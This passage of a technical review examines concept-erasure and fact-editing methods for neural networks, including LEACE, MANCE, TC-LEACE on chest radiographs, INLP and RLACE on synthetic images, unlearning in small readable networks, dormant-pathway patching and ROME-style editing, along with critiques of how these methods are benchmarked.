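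The theorem describes an ideal outcome but doesn't show that training will reach it. It also has the same weakness as counting bits. The *a*/*b* edit passes both of the theorem's tests, because it is independent of gender and anyone who knows a person's gender can work out their seniority from it, yet it is useless to the employer.

In practice, the method reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT's representations to about 56%, close to chance, while profession could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy. That was at least 13 points higher than with Obliviator, even though the method used no profession labels. On DeepSeek, profession accuracy was 76%, compared with 50–70% for Obliviator. The decoder can also steer a model if the engineer gives it a label different from the true one. Steering the language model Qwen2.5-7B this way reduced the average toxicity score of its text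 from 0.163 to 0.074. Adding a fixed direction instead reduced the score to 0.076, but the text was slightly less fluent.

A further assumption is that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues point out that without this independence, erasure and preservation can't both be perfect. They simulated data with three hidden factors and made the concept depend more and more on one of them. The concept stayed erased and the two unrelated factors were almost fully preserved, but less of the third was preserved as the concept came to depend on it more. This is a reasonable way for erasure to fail, though the third factor might be the one an engineer cares about most.

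### Keeping edits close to natural representations

The representations that a model computes for real inputs probably fill only a thin, curved region of the available space. An edit that pushes a representation out of that region may disturb many other concepts, including ones nobody thought to check. *MANCE* (short for "manifold aware concept erasure") is designed to limit this damage by moving each representation only in directions in which those of real inputs vary.

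For each representation, the algorithm finds the nearest unedited representations, its neighbours, and the main directions in which they differ from one another. It trains a small neural network to detect the concept and calculates which change to the representation would most affect this detector's prediction. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along the neighbours' main directions, favouring those with the most variation, and moves the representation by at most a set fraction of its average distance to the neighbours. It repeats this for many rounds, training a new detector every eight, after which the concept should be hard to detect.

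The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the directions in which the two groups' variances differ most. The second step would handle the example of ±1 and ±3, where the variances are 1 and 9, but it would have to delete the entire representation, which is only one number.

The tests covered 119 settings. Of these, 39 were language settings, which paired each of the 13 models with each of the three concepts. The other 80 used 40 facial attributes, each with two sets of other attributes to preserve. The main measure was the leak, which is how far a new neural-network probe's accuracy stayed above that of always guessing the most common label. The edit could lower accuracy on something worth keeping, such as profession, by no more than a fixed amount. When that limit was one point, adding MANCE after LEACE reduced the average leak in the language settings from 19.1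 points to 1.5. Adding it after INLP, the older method of repeated projections, reduced the leak from 15.2 points to 1.8.

MANCE++ came within half a point of chance in 19 of the 39 language settings under the one-point limit and in 32 under the three-point limit. Obliviator did so in 13 under either limit. Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to erase because it is closely tied to profession. MANCE++ erased it from only 3 of the 13 models with a loss of one point or less, but from 12 with a loss of up to five.

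These impressive results make nonlinear erasure look much more practical than Obliviator's curves did, but I am more cautious about the explanation. A version without the geometric constraint left leaks of 6 to 10 points, and *MANCE* attributes the difference to the constraint. However, that version also replaced the individual step limits with a single shared step size, so some of the difference may have come from steps that were too big.

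The measurements also somewhat favor MANCE. For each run, the study picked the step with the least leakage using the same held-out data on which it reported the results, which makes any method that takes many steps look better. MANCE also trains against small neural networks and is then tested with another small neural network. Given Akbari and colleagues' experience with the support vector machine, it should be tested with other kinds of probe too. *MANCE* describes its results as measurements under a fixed protocol, not as guarantees.

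### When the attribute and the task go together

The other gap would remain even if all readers were linear. He and colleagues consider a task that recipients are allowed to perform, such as detecting a disease, when a sensitive attribute is more common among people with the disease. An edit satisfies LEACE's theorem if it makes the mean representation the same for every value of the attribute. If the means are also compared within each task label and are equal there, a linear score reveals nothing, on average, about the attribute beyond what the diagnosis already reveals. They prove that no edit can equalize the means both overall and within each label and still leave a linear signal for the task.

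Take any linear score of the edited representation, and suppose its mean doesn't depend on the attribute among people with the same task label. Call that mean g₁ for people who are positive on the task and g₀ for people who are negative. Let π₁ be the proportion of positives among people with the attribute, π₀ the proportion among people without it, and β = π₁ − π₀. Then

mean score with the attribute = g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀)

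mean score without it = g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀)

difference = β(g₁ − g₀).

For the overall means to be equal, this difference must be zero. If the attribute and the task are associated, β isn't zero, so g₁ = g₀. This holds for every linear score, so no linear probe can predict the task better than a constant guess.

Suppose 80% of people with the attribute are positive and 30% of people without it are, so β is 0.5. A score of 1 for positives and 0 for negatives averages 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. An edit could make these averages equal by lowering the score of everyone with the attribute by 0.5. But then positives score 0.5 if they have the attribute and 1 if they don't, so the score now reveals the attribute among people with the same label. The edit also makes the task harder, because the gap between a positive with the attribute and a negative without it shrinks from 1 to 0.5.

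Nonlinear methods face a version of the same conflict. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 80% of people with the attribute and 30% of the others. If predictions are independent of the attribute, the same fraction *p* of each group must get a "yes". At least 0.8 − *p* of the people with the attribute and *p* − 0.3 of the others then get the wrong answer. If the groups are the same size, the average error rate is at least 25%, even if the original representation predicted the task perfectly. A better erasure method cannot avoid this loss, because it follows from requiring predictions to be independent of the attribute.

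Akbari and colleagues measured how the damage from erasing dialect grows as dialect becomes more strongly associated with sentiment. They used happy and sad tweets, varying the share of happy tweets in African-American English and reversing the proportions for the sad ones. Then they erased dialect until a classifier could detect it only 55% of the time.

| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after | Loss (points) |
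|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.38% | 74.53% | 0.85 |
| 60% | 75.57% | 69.62% | 5.95 |
| 70% | 74.16% | 62.82% | 11.34 |
| 80% | 72.37% | 57.82% | 14.55 |

When there was no association, erasure barely reduced accuracy. At 80%, it left a two-way classifier not far above chance. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed samples, which distort the estimate of how dialect and the representation depend on each other. That is probably part of the explanation, so a more representative sample would help. But if the skew exists in the population and not just in the sample, some of the loss will remain however good the estimate is.

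An association also complicates the question of what counts as a leak. Anyone who knows the task label can guess the attribute from it without looking at the representation. He and colleagues call this *imputation*, and measure it by AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, counting ties as half. The most that the task label alone can achieve is

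AUC = 1/2 + |β|/2.

With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the label ranks a pair correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and wrongly with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The remaining 0.38 are ties, which count half, so the total is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. An attacker who scores above 0.75 must be getting information from the representation beyond what the label reveals. A lower score doesn't rule this out, because the attacker may be making worse use of the label information.

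### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The permitted task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. The sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air, so its presence reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of 0.886.

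The table shows AUCs on new patients for representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs. TC-LEACE is He and colleagues' alternative to LEACE.

| What the reader predicts | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
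| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE passed two common audits even though the edited data still disclosed patients' treatment. The first audit trains a linear probe for the tube on the edited data and checks that it does no better than chance. The probe scored exactly 0.5 every time. The second compares an attack on the edited representations with a prediction from the diagnosis alone. The attack scored 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still rank a patient with a tube above one without 77% of the time.

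The first audit was certain to pass because the best linear probe always scores 0.5 on the data used to compute the edit. It would score 0.5 even if the hospital had assigned the tube labels at random, so the result is not evidence about new patients. Testing the probe on new patients does provide evidence, but only about linear probes and only about the population as a whole.

LEACE also made the permitted task much harder for linear probes, whose AUC fell by 0.176. Nearly three quarters of that loss came from comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without, as we would expect from the proof. Before the edit, a linear probe ranked a treated pneumothorax above an image with neither pneumothorax nor a tube about 95% of the time. Afterwards it did so only about 61% of the time, and treated cases had become harder to detect than untreated ones. Some loss was desirable, because the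 probe had probably been using the tube as a shortcut, a known fault in pneumothorax classifiers. But AUC among patients without tubes also fell, from 0.886 to 0.808.

### Erasing within each task label

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) equalises the mean representations of patients with and without a tube, separately among those who have a pneumothorax and those who don't. The covariance between the representation and the presence of a tube has one part that exists among patients with the same diagnosis and another that arises only because tubes and diagnoses are correlated. LEACE makes the total covariance zero, while TC-LEACE removes only the first part. The hospital needs tube and diagnosis labels to compute the edit, but can then apply it to patients without either label.

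TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the performance that linear readers lost under LEACE, cutting the loss from 0.176 to 0.042. Disclosure among patients with the same diagnosis stayed about the same. So most of the loss under LEACE came from hiding only what the diagnosis itself reveals. TC-LEACE also scored higher than LEACE on patients without tubes (0.854 against 0.808), so the gain didn't come just from restoring the shortcut.

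The edit is not a privacy solution. Neural-network attacks worked about as well as before, and the linear guarantee held only approximately on new patients. Only 170 images in the collection showed a tube without a pneumothorax, so about 100 were available to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues computed the edit on the same images that the hospital would release, linear attacks within each diagnosis fell to chance, at 0.502 and 0.483. With LEACE, these attacks still reached 0.564 and 0.530, so LEACE's problem there was its target, not a lack of data.

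Another defence, proposed specifically for chest radiographs, subtracts the average difference between patients with and without the attribute. For a yes/no attribute, this is the same as the "oracle" version of LEACE. The edit made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising a neural network's AUC from 0.877 to 0.944. The subtraction included the difference due to diagnosis, so it pushed apart patients who had the same diagnosis but different treatment.

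To see how general the pattern is, He and colleagues ran the same comparison on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, using four image models. One attribute in each pair was the task and the other was the secret. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label still had an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.90, and more than 90% of the original leakage within task labels remained. The attributes in most pairs were only weakly associated, so nonlinear reading was the main cause. The loss to linear readers was small on average, but several times larger in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. A formula based only on measurements before the edit accounted for 92–96% of the variation in that loss between pairs, so an engineer can estimate the loss before using LEACE.

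TC-LEACE's advantage was less clear on the photographs. It removed about two thirds of the damage that came from comparing people with and without the attribute when the association was strong, but did very slightly worse than LEACE when the association was weak. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant on the test He and colleagues had chosen in advance, after correction for the number of tests. The evidence for the method therefore rests on strongly associated pairs and a single medical example, whose data the researchers had explored before writing their analysis plan.

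Whether to equalise means overall or within each label depends on whether one trusts the labels. A pneumothorax is a physical condition, and it makes little sense to hide that patients with tubes are more likely to have one. In hiring, the label might be whether a past manager chose the applicant. If managers favoured men, equalising means only within each label will preserve their preference as if it were legitimate information. An employer might then reasonably equalise the means overall and accept lower accuracy, since some of the lost accuracy is in predicting biased decisions.

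## Experiments on networks whose concepts are known

Chest tubes and collapsed lungs often occur together, so when erasing one concept makes the other harder to detect, it is difficult to say how much of the damage a better edit would have prevented. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating their own data. If every shape in a set of images appears equally often with every layout, knowing the layout doesn't help anyone guess the shape, and a perfect edit could delete one without harming the other. Any damage to layout from deleting shape then comes from the edit or from the way the network stores the two concepts, rather than from a correlation in the data.

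Independent concepts also make probes more trustworthy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that it is hard to train a probe to ignore features that merely correlate with its concept. An edit based on a probe that relies on those features can remove the wrong thing.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, generated images that vary in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and stroke (clean or fuzzy). Each of the 18 combinations is a class with a made-up name such as "dax" and 1,000 training images. This design gives an exact target for classification accuracy after an edit. If the edit removes shape completely and nothing else, a classifier can still identify layout and stroke but has to guess among three shapes, so it should name the right class a third of the time.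 If the edit removes only stroke, the classifier should be right half the time.

In five vision networks, one round of INLP, the method of repeated projections, reduced the accuracy of probes for the removed concept to about chance, while probes for the other concepts mostly stayed accurate. But in all five networks, the classifier that named the class still got the removed concept right far more often than chance. Further rounds of INLP damaged every concept.

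### Three methods on one vision model

*Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms* used the same 18,000 images to compare INLP with two other methods. The project froze the weights of CLIP, a vision model pretrained on images with captions, and trained small classifiers of one to three layers on top. It repeated the work with five random seeds. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate before any edit.

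As before, removing one dimension with INLP lowered the probes' accuracy on the target concept but left the final classification intact. Some values, particularly ovals, were harder to remove than others. Removing more dimensions ruined all three concepts.

RLACE, which trains a projection against a classifier, lowered probe accuracy and class accuracy together, as it should if the class predictions rely on the information the probe detects. But the result depended heavily on the number of dimensions removed (1, 5, 10 or 15) and the number of training iterations (1,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 75,000). Removing one dimension was too little, and removing 15 did harm. Stopping at 10,000 iterations often worked better than the default 75,000, probably because the training doesn't converge, so running it for longer isn't a safe choice. Picking the best of the 16 combinations also overstates how well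 RLACE works, unless the project made the choice on separate images.

The remaining method, WTMT, is named after *What if This Modified That?*, the paper in which Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) introduced it. They run a model up to a chosen layer and give the activation to a probe. They then hold the probe and the model fixed and adjust the activation in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the probe's error against a chosen answer. Once the error stops falling, they run the remaining layers on the altered activation and check whether the output has changed.

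In their own experiments, Tucker and colleagues used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling." The missing verb is "was" if only the dog fell and "were" if the boy fell too. They altered BERT's activations so that a syntax probe detected one structure or the other, then checked whether the model's verb predictions changed to match. They found evidence that the standard BERT uses syntax to predict missing words, but that a version fine-tuned to answer questions doesn't.

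On the CLIP images, WTMT was good at changing one value of a concept to another, such as an oval to a rectangle, without changing the other concepts. Layout was the easiest concept to change and stroke was the hardest. Probes with three layers worked much better than linear ones, and edits to later layers worked better than edits to earlier ones. The method also did much better with a probe on the final layer, passing the error back through CLIP's own layers, than with a separate probe at the edited layer. This improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the search then optimises something very close to the final test. Tucker and colleagues note the resemblance to adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it.

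WTMT sets a concept to a chosen value rather than erasing it. It stops once the probe outputs that value, so traces of the original value may remain elsewhere in the activation. A bank that used WTMT to set every applicant's gender to "male" would still have to check whether it could identify the changed applicants with a different probe.

The project is modest evidence. It is an undated web page covering one model, and it presents most results as heatmaps and bar charts with few exact figures, so it is unclear how much better RLACE did than INLP. The INLP result is the most credible, since Lovering and Pavlick had already found the same pattern in five networks.

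### Redundant pathways or too few dimensions

The project attributes INLP's failure to networks having several redundant pathways for each concept, so that blocking one leaves the others intact. Some language models do store information redundantly. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) trained probes with random parts of the representation switched off, which forces a probe to use as many copies of the information as it can. These probes showed that question-answering models use syntax, which standard probes had missed.

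For the images, however, a simpler explanation follows from the equal-means theorem in *LEACE*. Shape and layout have three values each, and the means of three groups usually form a triangle. Making those means equal requires removing two dimensions, so removing one could hardly have erased either concept, whatever the network was like. The project's RLACE settings went from one dimension to five, skipping the two that the theorem suggests.

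INLP also removes a poorly chosen direction, the one a probe reads along. Ravfogel, first author on the papers for both methods, wrote in a LessWrong comment that the work on RLACE began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal, which it turned out not to be for classification. The poor choice of direction would also explain the damage from further rounds. If the contributions of layout, shape and stroke add up in the representation, the 18 class averages span only five dimensions (two for layout, two for shape and one for stroke). With so few dimensions, each poorly chosen projection is likely to remove part of another concept.

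It is also unclear what a redundant pathway would be in Lovering and Pavlick's experiment, because a linear classifier read the edited representation directly and no information could bypass the edit. Any surviving information about shape had to be in the remaining dimensions of the same vector, which means that INLP removed too few dimensions.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest another possibility, that a network might represent "dax" as a concept of its own, in addition to its layout, shape and stroke. The classifier might then use only that concept, which would be a larger version of the four-cluster example. To test the idea, an experimenter could use LEACE to remove exactly two dimensions for shape, then retrain the classifier. If class accuracy fell to about a third, that would mean INLP had removed too little. If it stayed high, the network would have to be storing shape in a form that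 linear erasure can't remove.

### Unlearning in networks with readable weights

Vision models like CLIP are still too complicated for anyone to check an edit by looking at their weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough that people can read their weights. Each network has two layers and learns a logical formula made of several rules. It answers "yes" if any rule is met, for example if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or if inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on. Each rule stands in for a concept. After training, some neurons have visibly large weights on the inputs of a particular rule, while others suppress false "yes" answers.

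Kodama and colleagues tried to remove one or two rules with three unlearning methods. *Gradient ascent* runs training in reverse on examples of the unwanted rule. The *task vector* method trains a copy of the network to be better at that rule, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. *Distillation* trains a new network, from random weights, to imitate the original on data without the rule. The researchers tuned each method so that the network missed every example of the erased rule but still recognised examples of the other rules.

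They then fine-tuned the edited networks for 60 steps and counted the steps until each network again recognised 80% of the examples of the erased rule. The table gives the median number of steps among networks that reached 80%, for formulas whose rules share no inputs.

| Method | Fine-tuned on the erased rule | On all rules | On the other rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 steps | 9 steps | 37 steps (54% never recovered) |
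| Task vector | 10 steps | 10 steps | 14 steps (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 steps | none recovered | none recovered |

Surprisingly, most networks edited with task vectors relearned the rule without seeing a single example of it (last column). Recovery was even faster when rules shared inputs, with a median of 6 steps for task vectors and no failures. This was possible because gradient ascent and task vectors left the weights pointing in almost exactly the same direction as before the edit (a cosine distance of at most 0.017, where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated). These edits had weakened the rule just enough for the network to get it wrong. Distillation left weights unrelated to the originals, with distances of about 1, but it is close to retraining from scratch.

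Kodama and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning undoes an erasure by reversing it or by moving the weights at random. For each neuron, they compared how a rule's weights moved during the erasure with how they moved during fine-tuning. When task vectors were used for the erasure, on average between 91% and 100% of the movement during fine-tuning lay along the line of the erasure. Random movement would give about 42% with four inputs per rule and 29% with eight. They conclude that fine-tuning tends to restore the original encoding.

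There may be a more mundane reason for the recovery, though the recovery itself isn't in doubt. The inputs of a rule are interchangeable, so erasure probably lowers all their weights by similar amounts, and any later training that raised them by similar amounts would move the weights back along the same line. Rules that were never erased showed nearly the same pattern, which fits this explanation.

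### Choosing a concept's direction before training

All of these methods have to find a concept in a network after training has determined where it is represented. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose the location in advance. Their networks compress a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. During training, a penalty of 1 − z·v pulls the representation z of each labelled red example towards a fixed direction v, here the first axis. Another penalty stops representations from bunching together. Training required labels for only about 83 of 96,064 samples (0.09%), and some of those labels were deliberately unreliable.

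When red lies along a known axis, the simplest edit is to subtract each activation's component along that axis while the network runs. If the network then outputs mid-grey for pure red, the mean squared error should be 0.25, because each of the three colour values is off by 0.5. The measured error was 0.28. The reconstruction errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white did not change to two decimal places.

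Deleting red permanently was harder, because the network could also use red's axis for cyan, its opposite. Setting the weights into and out of the axis to zero raised the error by 0.33 for red, but also by 0.34 for cyan. So Fraser and Wielopolski trained a second design that first pushes every colour off the axis and then draws red back. The same deletion then raised the error by 0.00 for cyan and by 0.34 for red, close to the 1/3 expected if the network outputs a random colour.

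This is the cleanest edit covered so far, though the cyan result shows that an engineer can know where a concept is represented without knowing what else is represented there. The figures also come from the best networks. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 of each design, set aside any that another run beat on every measure, and reported the one with the most selective edit. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error, with 1 as a perfect score. Over all 60 runs, temporary suppression averaged 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02) and permanent deletion averaged 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15), so some deletion runs must have been a good deal worse than the published one.

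### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

An edit can also produce exactly the right output without altering the information it was supposed to change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units that copies its input. For an input of x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so they call it dormant, and the output comes entirely from the third.

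*Patching* a direction means replacing an activation's component along that direction with the component from another input. If the input is 1 and the other input is 5, patching the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The difference along this direction came from the first unit, which is disconnected, but the patch split it equally between the first two units and so switched on the second.

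The third unit still holds the old value of 1, and the output is right only because the second unit now adds exactly 4. Suppose someone later fine-tunes the network and the weight on the second unit drops from 2 to 1. That unit is always zero on ordinary inputs, so no test on those inputs would detect the change. But the edited output would fall from 5 to 3, which is neither the old answer nor the new one.

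Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. When a sentence says that Mary and John go to a shop and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly continues with "Mary", partly by using the position of the repeated name. They searched for a direction carrying that position information in layer 8's *MLP*, a block that other researchers had found to contribute little to this task. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole block increased the preference by 8%.

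A direction in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, passed the same check. Its effect was 140.7%, more than enough on average to reverse the preference, and it was still 127.5% after the researchers removed the part that the relevant later components don't read. Such dormant routes are probably common, since at least three quarters of the dimensions in each of GPT-2's MLP blocks have no effect on the block's output. The search found one even after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers.

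The finding is relevant to fact editing. Makelov and colleagues show that in the middle layers of a larger GPT-2, a well-known method of editing a single layer's weights is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction. Such an edit can therefore work in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why earlier researchers found that the choice of layer mattered so little. It is a mistake to infer from a successful edit that the fact was stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in the edit itself, since its purpose is to change the model.

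Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, disputed the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the check to the copying network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the real route. When the part that can't affect the output is removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 rather than 5, so only 20% of the effect survives and the real route looks like an illusion.

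This objection is valid, although its details depend on the choice of scale. By the same calculation, the dormant direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the check ranks the two directions in the wrong order. If the remaining part is rescaled to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires, both directions keep all of their effect. Either way, the check doesn't correctly distinguish the two directions in this network. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP block has 768 outputs instead of one.

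Wu and colleagues also question whether there was much to explain in GPT-2, since patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with an effect of that size would change the answer reliably. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so Wu and colleagues have good reason to call that result overfitted.

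Much of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation, which an engineer doesn't need to settle. Both groups found a strong direction in the residual stream and a very weak one in the MLP block. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, because nothing can bypass the edit at that point. They also recommend checking which parts of the model write to and read from a direction, instead of relying on the output alone.

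### From small networks to large ones

Even a perfect score on the 18 classes would be weak evidence that editing works in a large language model. Three concepts fit easily into a representation with hundreds of dimensions, but researchers have found millions of features in a single commercial model, far more than its layers have dimensions. Many of those features must overlap, so removing one direction will usually disturb others. The labels in these experiments are also certain, because the program that draws an oval records that it is an oval, whereas nobody can label deception or racial bias so exactly.

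Fraser and Wielopolski expect anchoring to need a larger share of labels for language, and they don't know whether a large model would route information around the anchored layer. A developer would also have to choose the concepts before training, so the method couldn't be used on a bias discovered after release.

Failures in these simple experiments are more informative than successes, because a method that can't separate shape from layout when the two are independent is unlikely to separate gender from profession. But a failure may come from poorly chosen settings, as the INLP result shows.

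The main strength of these designs is that the concepts are independent, but this also removes the correlation between concepts, which did the most damage in the chest radiographs. Experimenters could reintroduce that correlation gradually. Lovering and Pavlick made a version of their images in which each class had its own colour 99% of the time. On images without that link, pretrained networks were about 75% accurate, compared with 98% for networks trained on the original images. Nobody has yet run the three editing methods on the coloured images, which would show how strong the correlation can be before each method starts removing the wrong concept.

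## Benchmark tests of edits to stored facts

Kodama and colleagues could read logical rules from their network's weights, but the language models that fact editing is meant for are far too large for anyone to read a fact that way. Researchers test an edit by asking the model questions and counting the right answers, and the results depend heavily on how they ask. Methods that succeed about 96% of the time under the usual tests succeed less than half the time when the model has to answer as it would for a user, and they provide almost no benefit when it has to reason from the new fact.

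### Finding a fact and overwriting it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (*rank-one model editing*), which most current fact editors build on. Researchers first look for where a model recalls a fact, using a procedure called *causal tracing*. For example, a model should complete the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers run the model on this prompt three times. In the first run, they run it normally and record every activation. In the second, they garble the words "Space Needle" with random noise, so the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". In the third, they use the same noise but restore one activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information about the fact.

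Meng and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls 1,000 facts. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.

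The next step treats one of these blocks as a lookup table. Its second weight matrix, W, multiplies a list of numbers k that represents the Space Needle (the *key*) and outputs another list, Wk (the *value*), which later layers use to produce "Seattle". To move the Space Needle to Paris, the engineer needs a new value v\*. A search finds one that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible how it completes "Space Needle is a". ROME then changes W so that the Space Needle's key k\* produces v\*:

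Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Here C describes how large keys tend to be in each direction and how their numbers vary together, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added matrix has a rank of one, so it can push outputs only along the single direction v\* − Wk\*. Any other key k gets a share of the same push:

share = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Suppose C is the identity matrix, the Space Needle's key is (0.6, 0.8) and another Seattle landmark has the key (1, 0). Both keys have length 1, so the share is their dot product, 0.6. The other landmark receives 60% of the push towards Paris, and the later layers determine whether that is enough to change the model's answer.

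ROME uses C to reduce this leak. If keys in ordinary text are larger along the first axis, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, C⁻¹k\* is (0.15, 0.8) and the share drops to 0.15/0.73, or 21%. The update puts less weight on directions that many other keys use, but it still affects another key unless that key is orthogonal to C⁻¹k\*.

ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". A successor, MEMIT, writes many facts at once across several layers. AlphaEdit, another refinement, restricts the update to the *null space* of a sample of keys that the engineer wants to preserve, meaning the directions that none of those keys use. The update therefore doesn't change the edited layer's output for those keys.

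In the example, protecting (1, 0) means that the update can act only on the second number. The Space Needle's key has only 0.8 in that position, so the update must be stronger to produce the full change. A third key at (0, 1), which wasn't in the protected sample, would now receive 1/0.8 = 125% of the change, up from 80% under the original formula with C as the identity. AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, which reduces this effect, but its exact protection covers only the sampled keys.

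### Whether tracing shows where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that tracing, a method meant to locate the layer where a model stores a fact, was a poor guide to which layer to edit. The study used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits that model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, but editing those layers still changed the model's answers.

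The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation probably came from that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editors, models and measures of success. They also designed an editing task to match the tracing procedure as closely as possible. Tracing predicted some of the success on that task, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

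The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found may explain this, because an edit that works through one of them can leave the stored fact intact elsewhere.

### From 96% to 38.5%

The usual tests measure reliability, generality and locality, as in the example of Mexico's president. Some also measure *portability*, or whether the model can reason from the new fact. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact benchmark from 21,919 false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the correct answer was more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning also scored 100% on the edited prompts, but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

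This was an advance in precision, but the scoring is lenient. It checks only which of two answers the model gives a higher probability, so a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 2% and "Seattle" 1% would pass even if it then output "London". Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared scoring rules on the same edits. MEMIT was the best of four editors on CounterFact under the two-answer rule, with 86.6% on GPT-J, but the worst, with 31.2%, when they counted how many tokens of the new answer the model ranked as most likely.

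Searching the model's text for the right answer can produce false matches. One edited model received credit for saying where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked because it mentioned, some sentences later, that he was born in Rome.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested editing methods under conditions that resembled ordinary use. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers. On Llama 2, the edited models answered 38.5% of these questions correctly, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. A fine-tuning method did best, at 61.1%, and ROME reached 58.5%. Realistic testing also reduced the average score on zsRE, an older benchmark, from 95.6% to 43.8%, so harder questions were not the main cause of the drop.

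Yang and colleagues traced the gap to four choices in the usual tests:

- The test prompt is identical to the one used for the edit, with no instructions around it.
- The tester feeds the model the correct answer as it goes along, a practice called *teacher forcing*.
- The test ends when the output is as long as the correct answer.
- The score gives partial credit for matching tokens.

Teacher forcing hides the most failures. One question in QAEdit is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose the edited model starts with "Pablo". The test marks that word wrong, replaces it with "Horacio" and has the model predict the next word. "Coppola" is now easy to predict, so the model gets half marks for an answer it would not have given a user. Feeding in the answer also fixes the length of the output, so the test doesn't show what the model would have written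 beyond that length.

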